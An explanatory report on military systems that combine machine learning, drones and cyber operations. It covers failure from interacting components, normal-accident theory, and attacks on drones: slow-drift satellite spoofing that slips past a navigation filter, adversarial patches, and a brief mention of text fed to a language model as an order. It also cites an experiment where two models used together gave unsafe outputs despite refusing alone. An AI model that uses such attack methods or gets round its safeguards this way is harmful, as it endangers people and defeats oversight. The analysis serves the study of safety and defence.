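# Combining AI, robotics and cyber capabilities in military systems: complexity, testing and command

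## What is being combined, and why is the combination new?

A combined military system is one in which machine learning, uncrewed vehicles and networked software or cyber operations depend on one another. Armed forces have used each of these for years, but they mostly bought them separately and gave them separate crews. Now the output of one more often becomes the input of the next. For example, one program finds a target in a video feed, another picks a drone to attack it, and the drone's route is safe only if a team of hackers has disabled the right radar.

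In machine learning, engineers fit software's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. Much of its military use so far has been sorting pictures and signals, because sensors collect more of them than people can look at. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, is the usual example. According to ARI, a US advocacy group, it picks out objects of interest in drone video much faster than human analysts did.

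Robotics supplies the aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that carry sensors and explosives to places where a commander would rather not send a crew. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses actions towards a set goal without a person directing each step. Many drones don't meet that definition because a pilot mostly controls them by radio.

A cyber operation uses computer networks or code to spy on, disrupt, alter or defend a system. It lets a force with drones see inside the enemy's networks, and sometimes switch off a radar without hitting it.

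Cyber operations differ from electronic warfare, though people often group them together. Electronic warfare uses radio and other signals to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's equipment. A jammer, for example, drowns out the satellite-navigation signal at a drone's antenna, so it works even if the receiver's software has no flaws. Its effect usually ends when the transmitter is turned off or the drone flies out of range. A cyber operation needs a way into code or data, which may take months to prepare, and the damage can remain after the attacker has left. Spoofing, which means sending false signals or data that a system accepts as real, can be either kind of attack. A false satellite signal is electronic warfare and a false entry in a target database is a cyber operation, but both can send a drone to the wrong place.

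Militaries combine AI, robotics and cyber capabilities to support command and control. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) follows the US military in defining command and control as a designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. It distinguishes command, which sets the aim and the starting conditions, from control, which changes those conditions as events unfold. The definition does not specify who or what performs each function, which is useful now that software performs some of both.

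### A group of drones, from sensing to action

Suppose a brigade sends twelve drones to find missile launchers hidden forty kilometres behind the enemy's front line.

The work starts at headquarters, where planning software uses maps, weather, fuel and the known positions of enemy radars to produce routes and a timetable. One line of that timetable comes from a cyber team that has broken into the enemy's air defence network and expects to freeze one radar's display between 02:10 and 02:25. The routes cross that radar's coverage during those fifteen minutes. The drones carry only a route and a time, with no record of how the cyber team arrived at its estimate.

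In flight, each drone computes its position and the exact time from satellite signals. Its camera passes images to a learned target recogniser, which returns a label ("launcher"), a score for how well the image fits the label, and a location in the image. Other software on board converts that location into a map coordinate, using the drone's position and the camera's angle. An error in the drone's position therefore causes an error in the coordinate, however good the recogniser is. The drone then sends the label, score, coordinate and time to the other drones in a short message over a shared data link. The image may stay on board, because radio bandwidth is scarce. A second drone that receives the message may change course to take another look.

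Headquarters receives messages from all twelve drones. The planning software merges messages that seem to concern the same object, ranks the results and pairs each target with a drone. An officer reviews the list and approves or refuses each pairing. Headquarters sends each approval over the link as an order. One drone dives, another films the result, and the software uses the footage to update the plan. Meanwhile, the cyber team watches the air-defence network. If the radar's display starts working again sooner than expected, the team warns headquarters, and the software reroutes any drones that have not yet crossed.

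Most of these handovers leave out some information. The officer sees a symbol on a map, but not the pixels behind it, the quality of the satellite fix or the cyber team's doubts about 02:25, unless somebody designed the messages to carry them. The drones, recogniser, data link and planning software may also come from four different suppliers. Engineers call this arrangement a system of systems, meaning separately built systems connected to do a task that none does alone.

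### Written rules and learned behaviour

The basic combination is old. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, have for decades linked radar, computers and missiles closely enough that, under defined conditions, they can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

ARI, which wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, says the new element is the underlying software. Patriot and Aegis, by contrast, run on IF-THEN rules. A simple rule might mark an object as hostile if it is approaching faster than a set speed, is heading towards the ship and returns no friendly identification code. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace why.

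A learned recogniser has code too, but reading it is little help. Each layer of a neural network, the usual design, does the same piece of arithmetic:

h = f(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers (at the first layer, the brightness of the pixels), W and b are stored numbers, f is a simple fixed function, and h is passed to the next layer. Engineers write that line once. The network's behaviour depends on W and b, often millions of values, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody can inspect those values and find the one that makes the network mistake a bus under a camouflage net for a launcher.

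The behaviour also depends on what the training examples contained. ARI describes a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. It would still label images there with high scores, and nothing in the output would show which labels were wrong.

The difference between rule-based and learned systems is easy to overstate. ARI acknowledges that rule-based systems have produced tragic accidents, and claims that their logic was understandable in retrospect, which does little to prevent an accident. A large program of written rules can cover more combinations of circumstances than anyone will ever trace. But an investigator can at least find which rule was applied, while most of what anyone can establish about a learned component comes from running it and observing what it does.

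That makes test and evaluation very important. Richard and colleagues, following the UK Ministry of Defence, describe it as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how a system behaves and performs. Testing produces data under stated conditions, and evaluation is a judgement on that data against stated criteria. Whether to put the system into service is a separate decision, usually made by someone outside the test organisation who must also consider cost, schedule and military need.

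### Three interactions

Much of the work on these technologies takes them one at a time. Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, published in 2017 by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, tried to consider them together. Vignard complained that diplomats, who dealt with autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate forums, treated each technology as if it were evolving in isolation. Few experts, Vignard added, had considered how the two might interact by accident. But Vignard also set electronic warfare aside as beyond the paper's scope. Nine years later Richard and colleagues confined their study to AI agents and left out classical machine learning, which is roughly what the recogniser in the drone example uses. Studies need such limits, but a combined system can include the technologies they exclude.

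Vignard named three interactions. In the first, cyber operations both encourage autonomy in weapons and counter it. The argument under that heading is mostly about the reverse, how autonomy encourages cyber operations. The more an army relies on autonomous machines, the more its opponent gains from a cyber operation that disables them, perhaps through a flaw that is unknown to the maker and kept in reserve until needed. Makers then harden their systems, and attackers look for better flaws. Only a footnote covers how attacks encourage autonomy, and the attack it discusses is jamming. ARI gives this effect more weight, calling lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy because a drone that cannot act alone is useless once it loses its link.

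Together, the two arguments form a loop. If the enemy jams the link in the drone example, the brigade has a reason to let the drones attack without waiting for the officer. Once the brigade allows that, the enemy's cyber team has far more reason to corrupt the target recogniser.

Vignard next lists unintended interactions and emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that a whole system shows but none of its parts shows when tested alone. The analogy is the stock-market flash crash, in which trading programs each follow their own correct logic but together cause a collapse before anyone can step in. Vignard expects that something similar could happen between opposing forces, or inside a single force whose systems come from different suppliers. In the second case, common code helps the parts fit together but also copies any flaw into every weapon that runs it.

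The remaining interaction is the vulnerability of autonomous weapons to cyber attack. They share some of this vulnerability with other weapons. Vignard cites a 2014 review by the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who found significant weaknesses to cyber attack in nearly all the weapon systems his office had tested. Autonomy makes the problem worse in two ways. A machine that stays out of contact for a long time gives an opponent longer to find and use a flaw, and its owner may be unable to repair or recall it. Operators who are used to clever, unexpected moves from a learning system are also less likely to suspect tampering when it does something strange.

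### How far combination has gone

None of the programmes below, as their sponsors describe them, combines every part of the drone example in one system, though several cover one section of the chain.

Agent Network is software for military headquarters that uses AI agents. An AI agent is a language-model program that plans steps, uses software tools and keeps information between steps. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with three regional commands, and the software builds on products from the companies Palantir and Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled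 Battle Management* reports that the department unveiled Agent Network on 25 June 2026 and that its first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting.

The department insists that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the January 2026 strategy behind the project described a wider role for agents, covering everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Both accounts can be true, since an agent can help with a strike without choosing it. But an agent can still influence a choice that is left to a person. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which selects its own sources already holds part of the power to decide, because it determines what information the commander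 has to reason with.

On the evidence so far, the June event was an announcement, although the department calls it a launch. It included a promise of rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding" but no test results or date of entry into service. The department's chief digital and AI officer was nevertheless already describing "warfighting AI at operational scale". Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concerns about the power of such agents and who governs them.

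Militaries have already used simpler agents in war. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, interviewed the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists on the command's operations floor built about 33 applications in two weeks. They ran them inside Maven, by then a general platform for military data, and a Palantir product managed the AI agents. One application summarised diplomatic cables about access to bases and airspace. About half the applications remain in use. These figures come from the official, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* found no second report to confirm them. ARI also cites press reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven during operations against Iran and that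 AI-assisted targeting increased the pace of strikes.

Uncrewed hardware is in service in large numbers. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, received more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). These are equipment counts, so they don't show how many of the drones run learned software or whether the attack drones and counter-drone systems exchange data.

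The links between machines are mostly still in trials. At Fort Bragg, soldiers used autonomous trucks, robotic mine-breaching equipment, drone swarms and counter-drone tools together to break through an obstacle, and a person had to authorise the counter-drone turret's fire (Military Times, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026). The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator aims to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of vehicles that were not designed to work together. Vendors are competing in live tests for up to $100 million, and the Department of War will publish results when the contest ends, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

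Claims about speed need care at this stage. In *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, Osborn (2026) says a new Army network cuts the time from sensor to shooter "from minutes to milliseconds", but a paragraph later says from minutes to seconds. Seconds and milliseconds differ by a factor of about a thousand. The article's evidence is an interview with an officer on the programme.

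Judging by public information, the cyber strand is the least advanced. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents Biddle obtained on an Army plan for AI agents that would break into enemy networks. It is not known whether a working tool exists. A proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the US military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters, is also still a plan. Its target date for initial capability is 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

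Other countries are working on parts of the same chain. Sweden unveiled a drone swarm for its ground troops in January 2025. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of the demonstration, in which ten small drones flew over snowy forest and sent pictures to soldiers. This was much less demanding than operating a swarm under fire.

Ukraine has gone further under the pressure of war. Its forces share a digital battlefield map, Delta, that draws on drone feeds, and some of its attack drones carry recognition software to keep tracking a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Ukrainian companies now compete for American orders. Six of the eight vendors that qualified for a US trial of reusable bomber drones in November 2026 were Ukrainian, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*.

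The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power described a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which would use networks, large data sets and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system of forces and then strike them from several domains at once. Because the report is a rival's account of a doctrine, it is weak evidence of what Chinese units can do today.

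## Why can a combined system fail when every part works?

Suppose two of the twelve drones photograph the same missile launcher. The supplier of their navigation units promised positions accurate to within 100 metres, and both drones stay inside that limit. One places the launcher 80 metres too far east and the other 80 metres too far west. The planning software comes from another supplier, whose engineers set it to treat reports more than 150 metres apart as separate objects. These reports are 160 metres apart, so the officer at headquarters sees two launchers and approves an attack on each. The first drone destroys the launcher. The second finds no intact launcher and dives at a farm lorry, the closest match it can see.

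Every component met its specification, but two of the specifications were incompatible. An engineer who saw both figures together would have quickly spotted the error. One could blame complexity, because a system of this size contains far too many such pairs for anyone to check, or ordinary bad engineering, because somebody should have checked this pair. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, made the best-known case for blaming complexity.

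### Perrow's two conditions

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999), first published in 1984, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

Interactive complexity is the presence of many links between parts that can combine in unplanned ways. Most interactions in any system are what Perrow called linear, meaning that they follow the planned sequence or that an operator can at least foresee them. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, for example, what happens next is unplanned but easy to understand. Complex interactions occur through links that no one intended, or that a designer added for a rare situation and the crew has since forgotten. Complexity depends less on size and sophistication than one might think; Perrow classed universities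 as complex and the production of F-16 fighters as linear.

Tight coupling means that parts are linked so fast or directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow listed its signs: the process can't wait, its steps must run in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or people. Backups must be built in from the start because there is no time to improvise them. A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, or the reverse. According to *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US government health-care research agency AHRQ, many health-care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

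People can usually manage a system with only one of these properties. If it is complex but loosely coupled, operators get surprises but have time to sort them out. If it is fast but linear, designers know which failures to expect and can install the right safety devices. When a system has both properties, operators face an event they don't understand while it is still spreading, and their response may make it worse.

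In the drone group, much of the complexity comes from the satellite signal, which supplies both position and time. The planning software uses the position to match reports, and each drone relies on the time to pass through the radar gap between 02:10 and 02:25. One faulty receiver can therefore shift a target on the officer's map and make the drone late for the gap. An officer trying to make sense of the map would have no obvious reason to think about the radar.

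How tightly the parts are coupled changes during the mission. Before launch the coupling is loose, because headquarters can postpone, swap a drone or redraw a route. Inside the radar's coverage it is tight, because there is only one fifteen-minute gap and a drone can't stop and wait for advice. It loosens again when the drones circle near their targets, waiting for the officer's approval. If jamming cuts the link and the brigade has authorised the drones to attack without approval, they don't wait, and the best chance of catching the mistake about the lorry is lost.

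Perrow thought accidents were inevitable because small failures are certain in any large system. He included design, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment, as well as equipment, among the things that can fail, so the mismatched distances would count as a small design failure. Backups deal with most such failures one at a time, but sooner or later two or more will coincide in a way that no backup covers, and tight coupling will let the damage spread. Adding safeguards can't rule this out, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

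Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought the system's properties made them inevitable, though he described them as uncommon, even rare.

### Counting the combinations

A little arithmetic shows why nobody can examine every combination. Take ten components of the drone group: satellite receiver, camera, recogniser, targeting software, flight controller, data link, planning software, map of enemy radars, officer's display, and the cyber team's timetable. The number of pairs is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45. The number of triples is 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120. For groups of any size, each component is either in or out, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Subtracting the empty group and the ten single components leaves the groups of two or more:

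2^10 − 10 − 1 = 1,013

An eleventh component raises the total to 2,036, roughly double.

These figures are the maximum number of groups that could interact, and most groups don't. The camera and the cyber team's timetable, for example, exchange nothing. If each of the ten components passed data only to the next one in a chain, only nine of the 45 pairs would be in direct contact. Perrow himself held that the great majority of interactions in every system are planned and visible, and that complex ones are few even in the systems he called complex.

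The count doesn't estimate danger, because it includes neither the probability of a failure nor its consequences. Any system with ten parts, even a simple household appliance, has 1,013 possible groups of two or more parts. The count also leaves out timing, and the same pair can interact harmlessly at noon and badly at 02:12. Designers need to know which few groups really interact, and a diagram of the planned connections won't show them all.

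### From reactors to weapons

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, applies Perrow's argument to weapons that would select and engage targets on their own. It focuses on damage potential, the harm a system can do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person corrects it. If a weapon stops for approval before each shot, a person can halt it after one bad engagement. Without that pause, the same fault could repeat until the weapon runs out of ammunition. Drawing on Perrow's theory, Scharre also argues that better design and testing can make the fault rarer but can't rule it out.

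Everyone at a nuclear power station wants it to work, but a weapon also has an enemy looking for the combination that breaks it. That enemy won't share its software to let engineers test how the two sides' machines react to one another.

Part of Scharre's case for inevitability rests on exposure. If each mission carries a small independent chance p of an accident, the chance of at least one in n missions is

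1 − (1 − p)^n

If each mission has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% after 10,000 missions and over 99% after 50,000. The same arithmetic applies to a bolt that shears once in 10,000 flights, so it shows that rare failures eventually happen, but not that complexity causes them. Perrow's distinctive claim is that backups and alert operators, which can deal with a broken bolt, will sometimes fail against an interaction that nobody foresaw.

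In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), which covers synthetic biology and AI as well as autonomous systems, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig expected technologies that are "complex, opaque, novel, and interactive" to produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. Opacity and novelty make Perrow's problem harder. Perrow thought experience had made air traffic control simpler and less tightly coupled, but people haven't had time to gain that experience with a new technology. Engineers may also learn less from experience with a learned recogniser, because they can't directly see why it failed.

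Danzig points out that better weapons may deter attacks but can't deter accidents. Rivals copy the technology, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, so a country that gains superiority may also face more accidents, including those caused by other countries.

Scharre and Danzig disagreed about the remedy. Scharre wanted a person in the loop as a fail-safe, while Danzig judged that benefit to be small and shrinking. Neither gave an accident rate. Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally didn't exist yet, and Danzig wrote that nobody could reliably estimate the risks. Their arguments are good reasons to expect surprises, but a commander can't use them to estimate whether surprises will occur in one in ten missions or one in a million.

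### Four ways an assembly of agents can go wrong

Perrow's two conditions are broad, while Richard and colleagues focus on teams of AI agents in which one agent, the orchestrator, hands out tasks and combines the results. In conventional software, engineers fix the interface between two components in advance, for example "a distance, in metres, between 0 and 5,000". Between agents, the interface depends on what the sender writes and how the receiver interprets it. Tests on inputs that a tester chose are therefore a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave when another agent supplies the inputs. Richard and colleagues describe four ways this can lead to failure.

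A combined system can show emergence, meaning that it does something nobody can trace to a single component. The best figure Richard and colleagues offer comes from an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt. An attacker who used two apparently safe models together obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, though each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Richard and colleagues concede that an attacker chose this combination, so it differs from a headquarters system built to cooperate. They also point out that emergence can be welcome, since flexible joint problem-solving is a main reason for using several agents.

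Joint inconsistency means that outputs which are valid separately contradict one another when combined. Suppose three agents plan an attack on the missile launchers. The supply agent schedules fuel to reach a rocket battery by 06:00, which the roads allow. The strike agent schedules the battery to fire at 04:00, before the launchers move, and assumes that it already has the fuel to reach its firing position. The collection agent schedules a drone to film the result at 07:00, when the light is good, but the surviving launchers will have gone by then. An expert who reviewed each plan separately could pass all three, because the conflicts appear only when someone compares the timelines. In a human headquarters, the supply and operations officers would probably have found the fuel conflict by talking to each other. Richard and colleagues note that when an orchestrator takes over the coordination,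 the checking that happened in such staff exchanges is lost.

An error can also come to seem more certain as it passes along a chain of agents, a process called propagation. Suppose a recogniser reports a possible launcher with a middling confidence score. One agent summarises this as "launcher", a second combines it with an older report based on the same image, and a third reports to the officer that two sources confirm the target. Whether such an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. A checking agent at each handover would catch a garbled message or an impossible coordinate, but it would pass a well-formed message that is false.

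Configuration, or how the agents are connected, also affects how the system behaves. If the same three planning agents work in sequence, each can use the previous one's timeline and the contradiction over fuel may never arise, but it can arise if they work in parallel to save time. Richard and colleagues cite comparisons in which the choice of framework, the software that connects and schedules the agents, affected performance about as much as the choice of model.

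That last finding deserves some caution, because they also report that seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents claimed effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same system. An apparent effect of how the agents are connected may therefore be noise. The descriptions of the pathways are still sound, and not all of the pathways need a language model. The launcher and the lorry, for example, show joint inconsistency between two ordinary pieces of software.

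### One flaw, many copies

Engineers usually protect against failure with a second component that does the same job. In the drone group, a second drone takes another look at a suspected launcher. How much protection this gives depends on one number:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

If each recogniser is wrong once in 100 looks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. But if the two drones run the same network and see the same bus under the same camouflage net from much the same angle, the second will nearly always repeat the first's mistake. Both are then wrong about once in 100, so the second look makes the officer more confident but barely reduces the chance of error.

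In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several components that the designers had counted as independent. Software makes this easy because, as Vignard noted, systems that share code also share its flaws. Scharre contrasted this with people, who tend to make different mistakes. One soldier may misread a situation badly, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. A fleet of identical weapons could do so, and a commander could lose the use of all of them at once or see them all attack the wrong thing. Richard and colleagues raise a similar concern about fleets built on one or two foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Testing one system can't show that all of them will fail together.

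Buying different software from different suppliers is the obvious answer, but it gives up the advantages of uniform software. With uniform software, engineers test one product, crews learn one set of quirks, and one update repairs the whole fleet. Diverse software needs more testing and more translation between parts, and somebody has to decide what happens when two recognisers disagree. It also creates more of the mismatches that Perrow worried about. The farm lorry incident happened because two suppliers had made different assumptions about distance. The software may also be less diverse than the contracts suggest, if both suppliers adapted the same foundation model or trained on the same pictures.

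Using different components is most useful when one exists to check another, but only if someone has measured how often both are wrong about the same images. The fact that they come from different suppliers is not evidence that their errors are independent.

### The reply from the flight deck

A group of researchers thought Perrow was far too pessimistic, because some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few disasters. They called these high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes one example, flight operations aboard US aircraft carriers. One officer told the researchers that crews land aircraft on a rocking runway slick with salt water and oil, among live bombs. Nearly the whole crew changes about every forty months. Perrow's theory would lead one to expect regular catastrophes under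 these conditions.

The researchers found that crews retrained so constantly that the ship resembled one huge school. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for being wrong. Crews kept some equipment deliberately simple, and used manual, mechanical settings for the cables that stop landing aircraft. When one carrier lost two weeks of its preparation period, the researchers judged that the risks were visibly higher. This is an impression of one ship, unsupported by accident counts, but it is consistent with the claim that practice was partly responsible for safe operations.

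Later writers turned such findings into general advice. The list in *High reliability organizations* (2019) includes leaders who put safety first, redundant channels for communication and decisions, giving authority to the people closest to the danger, a strong safety culture, continuous training, and learning from near-misses.

It is less clear how far the carrier studies count against Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that most of the systems in these studies were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled by engineering definitions. The carrier research took place in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert an aircraft. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research looked at units such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole organisation. Good habits can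 also lapse quickly. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes how the culture of reliability on the US submarine Greeneville gave way within hours when crew members failed to question their captain.

In a passage that Scharre quotes, Perrow argued that trying harder to reduce failures "will help a great deal" but won't be enough for some systems. He was especially doubtful about safeguards. The publisher's summary of his *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. Redundancy can also fail to improve safety, because spare parts add complexity, may share a cause of failure with the originals, and can tempt managers to take bigger risks.

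US nuclear weapons had never detonated by accident, so they looked like the perfect example of high reliability. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to show a hidden history of close calls. This is a problem for the optimists, because an organisation can't learn from near-misses that it conceals. But Leveson and colleagues observe that the close calls could mean either that the country was lucky or that its defences worked each time.

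The high-reliability argument is weaker for a combined system because it relies on people being able to see the problem. A sailor on deck can see an aircraft in the wrong place and knows what to shout, but nobody working with the drone group can see the gap between 100 metres and 150 metres. Training and culture would help crews with the failures they can perceive. They would also help engineers before the mission, if the two suppliers had a habit of comparing assumptions.

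### What would count against inevitability?

Taken literally, Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems can't be disproved, because however long a system runs without an accident, a defender can say that it hasn't happened yet. We can still check whether complexity and coupling predict accidents, and the record gives Perrow little support. Leveson and colleagues point out that his chart of industries places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet commercial flying is remarkably safe. Mining ranks lower on both scales but has historically been very dangerous.

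Perrow partly answered this by writing that none of the mining accidents he described, among them a bulldozer reversing over a worker, was a system accident, because mining is neither very tightly coupled nor very complex in its interactions. Total accident rates are therefore the wrong measure. But he admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged how complex an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. A system's accident record can't test the theory if people classify the system after seeing that record. Air traffic control is an example of the problem. High-reliability researchers cite it as complex, tightly coupled and safe, but Perrow said that better organisation had reduced both its complexity and its coupling, and Leveson and colleagues say that engineers deliberately made it loosely coupled.

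Perrow's definition of a normal accident causes further trouble. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he reserved the term for cases where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blamed on management failures. Scharre was less strict and included Fukushima among his cases as an example of unexpected interactions with the environment. Under Perrow's rule, an ignored warning is enough to disqualify an accident, and investigators of big accidents very often find one.

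The year 2000 date change was the nearest thing to a public test of Perrow's theory. He had warned that small failures to read the date could cascade through interdependent systems, but little happened. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* offered two explanations, that people had heeded the warnings or that the danger was hype from the start, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) credits the repair work. Either way, it was a weak test, because the theory concerns failures that nobody is looking for, and in this case everyone knew the date and roughly which fault to expect.

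In a fair test of Perrow's theory, engineers would score system designs for complexity and coupling before seeing any accident records, which is close to what Perrow's footnote proposed. They would then compare systems with similar hazards, as Leveson and colleagues recommend, over similar periods of use. If the high scorers had no more accidents from unforeseen interactions than the low scorers, Perrow would be wrong in the sense that matters to a buyer. It would also weaken his theory if investigators kept tracing military accidents to known, fixable faults. That pattern would fit Jeffrey Ding's rival explanation, that the problem lies in how armed forces buy and develop software.

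Even a result that supported Perrow would apply to particular designs, not to whole technologies. Leveson and colleagues stress that engineers usually choose how complex and tightly coupled to make a system, and that removing a hazard generally works better than adding a backup. Perrow came to a similar view, recommending modules that keep a failure from spreading and that engineers can test separately. For the drone group, the informative trial would be to fly the same aircraft with and without the shared data link and automatic planning, and count the missions that went wrong even though every component met its specification.

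## How can an attack on signals, data or software change what a robot does?

An enemy can change what a robot does by giving one component a false input and letting the others act on it. The same sort of error can happen by accident, as when a drone dived at a farm lorry because two suppliers had made different assumptions about distance. An attack on a drone doesn't have to touch the motors, because the autopilot steers by a computed position and a planned route, and both depend on signals, data and code from outside the aircraft.

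An attacker can change what a robot does in five main ways: sending false navigation signals, altering the scene its sensors observe, corrupting training data, compromising links or suppliers, and supplying text that a language model treats as an order. In each case, the component that accepts the false input passes on a result in the normal format, and the next component will act on it unless something checks it against separate evidence.

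### False navigation signals

Satellite-navigation signals are very weak at ground level. Civilian signals also follow a published format, so a nearby attacker can imitate them with a stronger signal. Encryption makes military signals much harder to imitate, but cheap drones often carry civilian receivers. A receiver that locks on to the imitation reports a false position in the same way as a true one.

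A drone's navigation filter, the software that combines satellite fixes with readings from the drone's motion sensors, should catch a sudden false jump in position. It predicts where the drone should be and compares each new fix with the prediction. If a fix arrives every second and the filter rejects any that is more than 30 metres from its prediction, it would reject a sudden jump of a kilometre.

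An error that grows by 2 metres each second would pass. The first false fix is 2 metres too far east. The filter accepts it and moves its own estimate 2 metres east, so its next prediction is also 2 metres out. The next fix is 4 metres out, but only 2 metres from that prediction. After k seconds:

error in the fix = 2k metres

gap between fix and prediction = 2k − 2(k − 1) = 2 metres

The gap is still 2 metres after ten minutes, when the error has reached 2 × 600 = 1,200 metres.

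Most filters move only part of the way towards each fix, but this gives limited protection. If the filter closes a fraction K of each gap, the gap settles at 2/K metres. With K = 0.2, the gap is 10 metres, well inside the 30-metre limit, and after each correction the filter's estimate is only 8 metres behind the false fixes. The gap would exceed the limit only if K were below about 0.07, and a filter that gave satellite fixes so little weight would be slow to correct its own errors. The motion sensors also help little, because they measure acceleration and a steady drift involves hardly any.

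As the computed position drifts east, the autopilot steers west to stay on the route. After ten minutes, the map at headquarters shows the drone on its planned line, but the drone is 1.2 kilometres to the west. Its target recogniser still works correctly, but it is searching the wrong valley. If it finds a launcher there, the software will give the launcher a coordinate 1.2 kilometres too far east, and any drone that headquarters sends to that coordinate will miss it.

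A position source that doesn't use satellites would reveal the error. Suppose the drone estimates its position once a minute by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored map images. This estimate is wrong by at most 50 metres, and an alarm sounds when it differs from the satellite position by more than 100 metres. After one minute the satellite position is 120 metres out, so the difference is between 70 and 170 metres and the alarm may not sound. After two minutes the difference is at least 190 metres, so the alarm sounds. The drone is then 240 metres off course instead of 1,200.

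Checking the satellite fix against a position calculated from camera images works only if the camera's position is independent. To save computing, an engineer might have the software search only the part of the map around the filter's estimate, but a false estimate would then lead it to search the wrong area. The alarm shows only that the two sources disagree. Snow on the ground could spoil the map match while the satellite fix was correct, so somebody has to decide in advance what the drone should do after an alarm.

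The drones could also check one another's computed positions by using radio to measure the distance between them. If one transmitter captures several receivers with the same false signals, they all compute the same position, even when the drones measure 500 metres between them.

### Altered scenes and sensor inputs

An attacker can leave the position alone and mislead the recogniser. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a learned model gives the wrong output. The alteration can be very small, for a reason that follows from the arithmetic inside each layer. Ignore everything except one weighted sum:

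score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of a million pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding the results. A person would hardly notice if every pixel changed by 0.01. If the changes are random in sign, they mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all add up and the score moves by 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why a model that copes well with ordinary noise can still fail on a deliberately designed change of the same size.

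The example assumes that the attacker can edit individual pixels. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots, separates such digital attacks from physical ones, which change the scene itself. A physical attack might use a printed pattern or projected light, which has to keep working as the drone moves. Researchers therefore design patterns to work across many simulated heights, angles and lighting conditions. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, printed patches designed this way have succeeded more than 80% of the time.

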